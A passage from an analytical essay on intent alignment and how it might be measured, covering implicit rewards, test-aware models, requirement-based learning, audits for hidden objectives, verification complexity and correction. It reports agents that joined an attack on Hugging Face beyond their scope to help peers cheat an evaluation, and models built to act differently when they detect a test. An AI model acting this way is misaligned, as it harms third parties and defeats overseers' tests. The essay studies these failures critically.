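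On this view, the reward is less of a discovery than it sounds, because it redescribes the model's own tendencies as preferences, much as an observer could explain anything a person does by assuming they value doing it highly. Li and colleagues accept that nobody could recover the true reward this way, even with complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour, because many rewards would explain that behaviour equally well. They prove the weaker claim that if the model's probabilities are close to the expert's, its predictions about which of two replies is better will be close to correct. The guarantee gets looser as replies get longer. With α at 1 and an error of 0.01 in the log-probability of each token, it guarantees nothing about replies of 200 tokens or more.

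The experiments were nonetheless encouraging. On a benchmark of paired replies, the reward from a model with 7 billion parameters picked the better reply 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four reward models trained in the ordinary way. The method did best on questions about safety (91 per cent) and worst on the hardest pairs (49 per cent, where chance would give 50). But the 7-billion-parameter model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so its probabilities presumably reflected a good deal of earlier human guidance, and the test shows at most that developers could do without further ratings.

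Another result, from Li and colleagues, matters more for intent alignment. They gave the model different instructions and measured how well it judged replies in different fields. On the same academic pairs, it picked the preferred reply 77 per cent of the time with instructions for academic work, but 32 per cent of the time with instructions for literature and art. They rightly present this as a strength, since users can adapt the standard to their own needs. It also means that the weights alone didn't determine the standard, and somebody had to tell the model whose preferences to apply.

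The mathematics seems to have held up. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) reached a closely related result, that a model tuned on good examples implicitly learns a reward for every token. A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), repeats the derivation and states its main assumption, that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. This is a strong assumption for text from the open internet.

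The practical claim has held up less well. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the same derivation but argue that the reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, not whether it is sound, so a model trained on it can reinforce its own plausible mistakes. Their remedy uses several sampled solutions and keeps only those that pass a final check. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5 to 14.2 per cent better than the uncorrected method. Such a check is easier to apply to a sum than to a question about which photographs Joan would miss.

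A model can also improve only so far by rewarding itself. Li and colleagues raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 this way. They show that in theory a second round would achieve nothing, because the improved model is already the best one by its own reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar result, that self-rewarding can sharpen what a model already knows but can't add information. By that result, a model couldn't learn what a particular person wants done this afternoon by rewarding itself. Li and colleagues suggest adding occasional human feedback to stop a model from amplifying its own biases.

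Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide less direct evidence in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which compares two ways of getting a reward from a language model after training it on human preferences. The first reads a score from the model's internal representation of a reply. The second compares the probability the model gives the reply with the probability it gave before the training. The second relied more on the particular words and usually did worse when the test replies were paraphrases or translations, though it did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. The comparison doesn't test Li and colleagues' method, which needs no preference training, but it suggests, as Kwon's probes did, that a model's internal representations can hold information about quality that its choice of words doesn't fully reflect.

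Razin and colleagues also trained a model to judge proposed routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It told correct routes from incorrect ones 99 per cent of the time but never produced a correct route itself. That model lacked the ability to produce one, whereas a system that can both judge what its principal wants and do it may fail for a different reason.

### Acting on what the model represents

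The unsteered replies in Kwon's experiment are some evidence of a disposition. Three of the six models mostly respected a sender's wish for recognition, and the other three took some account of it. Two of those three, both Qwen models, offered feedback to nearly 80 per cent of senders who asked for criticism but to only 35 to 40 per cent of those who wanted recognition. So it would be too strong to say that the models ignore what they represent.

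This disposition is weak, though. In the smallest Qwen model, an explicit instruction not to give feedback raised the share of respectful replies from 65 to 93 per cent, but a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system would do roughly what the vaguer instruction says, and the model had the information needed to follow it. Kwon's interpretation is that the model took this instruction as permission to be helpful, which meant offering advice. Larger models may well do better.

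Much more capable systems can also recognise what their principal wants and do something else. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI evaluation and safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined what the agents had written while deciding what to do. They found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents active during that period, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

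These agents had identified the limit of their task. An agent that hadn't might have crossed it while trying its best to serve OpenAI, just as somebody might buy apples for a friend without knowing that the friend prefers oranges. The reasons Wijk and colleagues report mostly concern the other agents. The agents thought that helping the group find ways to cheat on the evaluation would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

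Some of the agents may have recognised the limit but still thought OpenAI cared more about results than about scope, since recognising a limit is not the same as knowing everything a principal wants. That reading is strained for agents that also recognised the attack as unethical. It also strengthens the case for corrigibility, because a system that respects limits only when it agrees with them offers its principal little protection.

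The finding has limits. The investigators read written reasoning, which may leave out part of what produced an action. They also had to delegate much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI systems, which Wijk and colleagues describe as often unreliable. They don't report what was in the agents' activations. The agents may have had a goal of doing what OpenAI wanted, but a stronger goal overrode it. Or they may have had no such goal, and represented the scope of the task only as a fact about the situation, as a burglar knows that a door is locked.

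## What could count as success

Suppose OpenAI retrained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, gave them a thousand hacking tasks, and found that they all stayed within the scope of their tasks. The agents might now be trying to do what OpenAI wants. Or they might have learned that hacking tasks from OpenAI are usually tests. Whether OpenAI should count the result as success depends partly on what it thinks alignment is and what it can measure.

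Most of the criteria that researchers have proposed fall into four kinds.

| Criterion | What somebody measures | What they have to assume | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour on tests | How often the system does something wrong on chosen tasks | The tasks resemble real use, and the graders recognise mistakes | All three views as evidence, none as a definition |
| Low loss to the principal over time | How much worse off she is than she could have been, by her own values | Her values are definite enough to score outcomes | Mainly the relational view, since a system could achieve this by luck |
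| An internal structure found and checked | What the system aims at, and whether that aim controls its behaviour | The tools read the aim correctly, and it persists in new situations | The structural view, and the pointer view if somebody also checks who the principal is |
| Continued correction that works | Whether people notice errors and fix them, and whether they stay fixed | People can see the errors and repair the damage | The relational view, and the others as evidence of a disposition to accept correction |

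Whichever criterion people use, they have to settle what the principal wants before seeing the results, because afterwards they could call almost any harm unintended.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the museum director picks 3,000 catalogue entries at random, and the system tidies them all without a serious mistake. If it made such mistakes 0.1 per cent of the time, the probability of a clean record would be

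0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05,

and at any higher rate it would be lower still. The director can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent. In general, *n* clean trials support a bound of about 3/*n*, so she would need about three million to bring the bound down to one in a million. If she found a single mistake among the 3,000, the bound would rise to about 0.16 per cent.

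The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If one volunteer typed all the entries and always made the same kinds of slip, 3,000 of them might provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones. The bound also covers only the kind of entry she sampled, so it would not apply to an archive of letters the museum acquired next year.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high, because a system that carries out ten million tasks a day would fail at 10,000 of them. Großmann argues that rare failures can dominate the risk at this scale, and that some could spread, for example if a faulty system can copy itself.

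*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a related contrast between capability research, which needs to demonstrate what a system can do, and safety research, which needs evidence of what nobody can make it do, even by trying hard. The paper therefore treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and considers a score of 99.9 per cent less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. If the museum's system made three mistakes in 3,000 entries and all three deleted the only record of a loan, the director would learn more from those three than from the other 2,997.

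### Systems that can recognise a test

Random sampling doesn't help if the system behaves differently whenever something suggests a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what follows from this possibility, using these definitions:

- An evaluation regime is a testing procedure. It can produce only a finite set of histories, each of which is a sequence of inputs and the system's responses.
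- A hypothesis about the system fixes how it would behave in every possible history, including those that no test produces.
- A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be the layout of a prompt, and the system needn't have a concept of a test.
- A hypothesis is verifiable under a regime if every other hypothesis predicts a different distribution of test results.

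The theorem assumes that testing is finite, that the system's behaviour may depend on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the tests can produce but different predictions elsewhere. No way of scoring the test results can then distinguish these hypotheses, so the tests identify only a class of policies that would all pass.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption. Finite tests don't establish how a system behaves on untested inputs, even if it can't recognise a test. If the system does have evaluation awareness, its behaviour outside the tests might differ systematically, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

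Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid to a goal without falling into lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has guardrails, but in ordinary use it has them only half the time. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. The table shows how often each failed in 100,000 runs of each kind.

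| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava regardless | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when there are no guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

That many test runs would justify great confidence that the second agent falls into the lava less than 0.02 per cent of the time, but only on bridges with guardrails.

Santos-Grueiro then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 1,500 examples to output a label meaning "refuse" when given instructions for an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when given instructions for ordinary deployment. On requests it hadn't seen, the model chose the intended label every time. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation instructions would have concluded that it always refused.

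The switch was fragile, though. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9 per cent. About two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that test results depend on surface details. But testers who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd about this model.

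The paper argues that we can't rely on training's preference for simple solutions to rule out such switches, since ordinary fine-tuning produced one so easily. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the training examples directly rewarded the switch. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, which was its stated purpose, but not how often one would develop unintentionally. A study by Deckenbach and colleagues, which Großmann cites, is more relevant to that question. The researchers fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures, and these models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can inflate a model's score.

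Developers can limit the problem by making tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound for this:

largest difference in behaviour ≤ √(2*I*),

where *I* is the amount of information that everything the system observes carries about whether it is in a test. The difference is in the probability of any given behaviour. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, *I* can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.69 (in nats, a unit of information). At 0.005, the probability of a behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. To bring that down to a tenth of a percentage point with this formula, developers would have to reduce *I* to 0.0000005. They would also have to estimate *I* for a system that might notice cues they had missed.

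None of this makes tests useless, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that a model which passes is deceptive.

### Many requirements instead of one score

A single average score can hide a serious weakness even when the system isn't reacting to the test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe two self-driving systems that learn to predict what human drivers do. System A predicts slightly better than System B on wide, empty roads but much worse when there is a hazard. Because hazards are rare, A may get the better overall score even though it is far more dangerous.

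Their alternative is Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for proving that a model which does well on sampled examples will do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC learning applies the same idea to requirements. Each requirement has a loss function that scores how badly the system does, a distribution of situations in which to score it, and a threshold for how much average loss is acceptable. The aim is to minimise

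the probability that a randomly drawn requirement has an average loss above its threshold.

Doing better on a requirement that the system already meets earns nothing, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for collisions.

The museum director might require the system to correct misspelt names and to keep records unless she approves their removal. She could score it on the first requirement using entries with misspelt names, and on the second using entries for lost objects. If she trained it on only some of her requirements and it also met those it had never encountered, that would be some evidence that it had learned what she wanted rather than how to satisfy a particular list.

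Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how strong this evidence can be. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and she wants to show that the system violates no more than 1 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1. She draws 600 new requirements at random and tests each in 35 new situations, or 21,000 situations in all. A system that violated more than 1 per cent of all requirements by that margin would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The reasoning is the same as for the 3,000 catalogue entries. About 300 requirements would be enough if she could measure each perfectly, but 35 situations guarantee only about a 50 per cent chance of exposing a serious violation, so she needs twice as many requirements.

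The guarantee applies to a system that the developers finished before the test. If they use the failures to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test. A good system may still fail by chance if it is right at a threshold.

If the system fails some requirements, an evaluator may want to know how much its training results overstate its performance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this difference the misalignment gap. Halving the error in an estimate of the gap takes about four times as many requirements and situations, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

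They also propose training a series of models, giving more weight each time to the requirements that earlier models handled badly, and then picking one at random for each task. The resulting mixture meets every training requirement on average if a single model could meet them all with some room to spare and ordinary training reliably makes progress whatever the weights. An individual model in the mixture may still fail some of them.

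Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system has to train on before it will meet new ones and, more basically, whether the requirements represent what people want. The director has no list of everything she wants, so she can't draw 600 items from it at random. She could write requirements herself or ask an AI system to generate them, but the guarantee would then cover only what that process tends to produce. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, the generator might have the same blind spots as the system it was helping to test. The 1 per cent of requirements that the system may violate could include the one she cares about most, unless she gives that one extra weight or tests it separately.

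The guarantee also doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness, because it requires test situations to come from the same distribution as those in real use, including any cues that would let the model recognize a test.

### Loss by the principal's own standards

If the director could write down how much she valued every outcome, she could measure directly what the system's behaviour cost her. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define alignment in this way. Given a person's reward function *R*, they call a policy π ε-aligned if

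*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*.

*V*\* is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve from state *s*, and *V*<sup>π</sup> is the expected total reward of this policy. If ε is 0, the policy is exactly aligned. Because the condition applies to every state, good performance in common situations can't make up for a disaster in a rare one.

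Brown and colleagues look for something like a driving test, a small set of questions that any aligned robot would pass and any misaligned one would fail. In one example, a robot on an island should reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each square of land it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough, one to check that the robot would rather go to the goal than visit more land, and the other to check that it would rather cross land than water.

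The tester needs so few questions because Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action by its own reward function. They also assume that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows about. Under these assumptions, the robot's answers about a couple of routes determine what it would do everywhere else. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to check a rational robot across infinitely many environments, provided the tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in both tests.

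The robot's reward function can differ from the person's, as long as every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person. A robot that values nothing fails this condition even if it has always behaved perfectly, because it would be equally satisfied with any other behaviour. A defender of the structural view would probably welcome that result, since the robot's good behaviour doesn't come from its aims.

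The tests get weaker as the assumptions become more realistic. If the tester can only see which actions a robot takes, she can't verify exact alignment, because a robot that acts correctly in some state may act differently the next time it is there. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's preferences. The best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

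Today's language models are not rational in this sense, and their answers to a few questions don't determine how they will behave elsewhere. A model with a hidden aim might also give the answers the tester hopes for. The method also needs a good approximation of the human principal's reward function, which feedback alone may not reveal. It therefore suits tasks where the principal's wishes are fairly settled, such as correcting misspelt names.

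### Auditing a model's aims

Auditors can look for evidence of a model's aims in its weights, activations and training data instead of asking the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models (the models that score replies during training) would rate highly, even when this made its replies worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

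The successful teams examined the model's internals, searched the training data and found prompts that drew out relevant information. A later benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 models with planted behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. In its tests, tools that did well on their own did not always help an automated investigator find the planted behaviour.

In these experiments, the researchers planted the aims themselves, so they know what the auditors should find. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they can't be sure whether it has no hidden aim or they missed one. Planting aims in similar models and counting how many the auditors find gives some idea of how often they miss one. But aims that develop by accident may be harder to recognise than aims that researchers chose and could describe.

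Suppose an auditor who has never met Joan examines the copy of the model that looks after her photographs. With good enough tools, the auditor could check that the model's decisions about deleting files depend on its estimate of what the account's owner wants. She could also check that this holds when the prompt looks like a test, that a correction from the owner changes the estimate, and that no conflicting aim, such as getting a high rating, takes over. These are all facts about the disposition that the pointer view requires, and she could test them with invented owners whose wishes she specified.

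The auditor could not check whether the model's estimate of Joan's wishes was right, because nothing in the model settles whether Joan wants the duplicates gone. To tell whether the model was estimating what the owner wanted or what the owner would approve, she would also have to know what the owner wanted. Invented owners help here too, as long as the model treats them as it would treat Joan. In Shah and colleagues' terms, an auditor might find a model's intrinsic reasons for doing something, but she would have to ask its designers whether they would endorse those reasons.

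Santos-Grueiro agrees that internal evidence can distinguish policies that look the same in tests. The agent that looks for guardrails must do something internally that the other agent doesn't, even when both cross the bridge safely. But researchers don't yet know how to establish that a particular internal feature amounts to lasting alignment rather than a superficial rule. An auditor who records activations only during tests has examined a finite set of inputs, and she would have to prove any claim about all other inputs from the weights.

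### Proving a property for every input

In principle, somebody could prove from a network's weights that no input leads to a forbidden output, but this can be computationally hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) examines the problem of deciding whether any input in an allowed range leads to an output in a given set, for feed-forward networks, which pass numbers through a fixed series of layers. The problem is NP-complete even when each layer contains only four numbers. This means that anyone who is shown such an input can quickly confirm it by running the network, but no known method can quickly find one or show that none exists in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

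The transformers behind most language models can be much harder to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified version in which each position in a text draws information from just one other position at a time. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two of them always agree, is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case either problem takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

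The difficulty arises because even a small transformer can count to enormous numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only moderately with a number *n*, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> symbols. When *n* is 10, this minimum length is a number with more than 300 digits. If accepting a text represented doing something dangerous, the transformer would be unsafe in theory, but any text that triggered the danger would be too long for anyone to type.

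Some papers draw sweeping conclusions from results of this kind. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims an "airtight case" that alignment is impossible, and says the barriers it describes remain even if people accept a small margin of error. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verification method can at once reject every system that breaks the rule, approve every system that keeps it, and finish in a reasonable time.

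But these are worst-case results, about methods that would have to work for every system and every property of some general kind. Developers only need to check a particular system, which they chose and could have designed to be easier to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters. Limiting the input length also helps, because it excludes the astronomically long texts in their proof. And a method that rejects some safe systems can still be useful, as long as it never approves an unsafe one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes that its theorem doesn't make every property intractable.

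*Reluplex* (2017) provides a working example. Its program checked properties of the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Since then, according to Bergsträßer and colleagues, researchers have made substantial progress in verifying feed-forward networks, but verifying transformers remains largely out of reach.

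Requirements for a collision-avoidance system can be written in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a similar formula for "do what Joan wants". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned, but that the question is decidable, though intractable, for systems that are guaranteed to stop, as ordinary neural networks are. The main practical difficulty it identifies for those systems is defining the function that judges which outputs are aligned. So even with unlimited computing power, nobody could prove intent alignment without first specifying the intent.

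Some useful properties don't depend on the details of what the principal wants. For example, Joan could require that nothing disappears from her folder unless she confirms it. Her computer's file system could enforce that rule whatever the model did, and the file system would be much easier to verify than the model.

### Correcting errors as they appear

Sometimes a principal doesn't need a guarantee in advance. In *Low-stakes alignment*, a post from 2021, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new feedback and retrain it. Developers then don't have to know beforehand how the system will handle unfamiliar inputs, because they can let it make mistakes, correct them and retrain it.

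Suppose the museum's system tidies 400 entries a week and gets one in a hundred wrong. The director looks through the entries on Friday, corrects about four of them, and uses her corrections to train the system. An error rate of 1 per cent is ten times the bound she got from 3,000 clean trials, but fixing the errors takes her only a few minutes a week.

This works only if she can see the errors. Otherwise, training on her corrections may teach the system to hide its mistakes, as in the example of the software assistant and its log. Low stakes therefore remove the worry about unfamiliar inputs, but feedback may still reward the wrong thing. The mistakes also have to arrive slowly enough for people to react. If a million copies of a system make the same mistake at once, the total damage may be serious before anyone can retrain them. Christiano's condition also rules out systems that could quickly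 corrupt their own training or take control of resources away from people, because a few bad decisions could then leave people unable to correct the rest.

When an error is irreparable, the average matters much less. If the museum's system fails 0.1 per cent of the time and makes 1,000 decisions in which a failure would be irreparable, the probability of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

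So after 3,000 clean trials, the director still couldn't rule out a failure rate that would probably lead to a permanent loss. Correcting the system afterwards might prevent another loss, but it wouldn't bring back what the museum had lost.

The stakes depend partly on the arrangements around the system. Joan can make deletions low-stakes by keeping a backup, and a bank can hold large payments for a day. People can do these things without settling what alignment is. They can also have a monitor review each action before the system carries it out. Großmann distinguishes this from reviewing actions afterwards, which can't prevent an irreparable error. Advance review isn't fully dependable either, and Großmann cites a finding that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know about it. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be undone under any arrangement.

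OpenAI's own criterion in September 2026 was whether a model reliably stayed within its authorised scope. According to a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to do this in internal tests.

This was a behavioural criterion, but the limits of behavioural tests matter less when a model fails, because Santos-Grueiro's theorem is about what people can conclude from a pass. A model that oversteps its scope in a test has shown that it will do so in at least some conditions, though if it recognised the test, it might have overstepped because it thought no harm could follow. Scope is also convenient to test, because developers can write it down in advance and testers can recognise a breach without knowing everything the principal wants.

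A model can stay within its scope without being intent-aligned. For example, it could respect every limit and still book a five o'clock flight for a woman who would hate it. A breach doesn't prove that a model is misaligned in Christiano's sense either, since it might have misjudged where its authority ended while trying to help. Whether the cause was misalignment or misjudgment, a breach would be a reason not to release a model that could do irreparable damage outside its scope.
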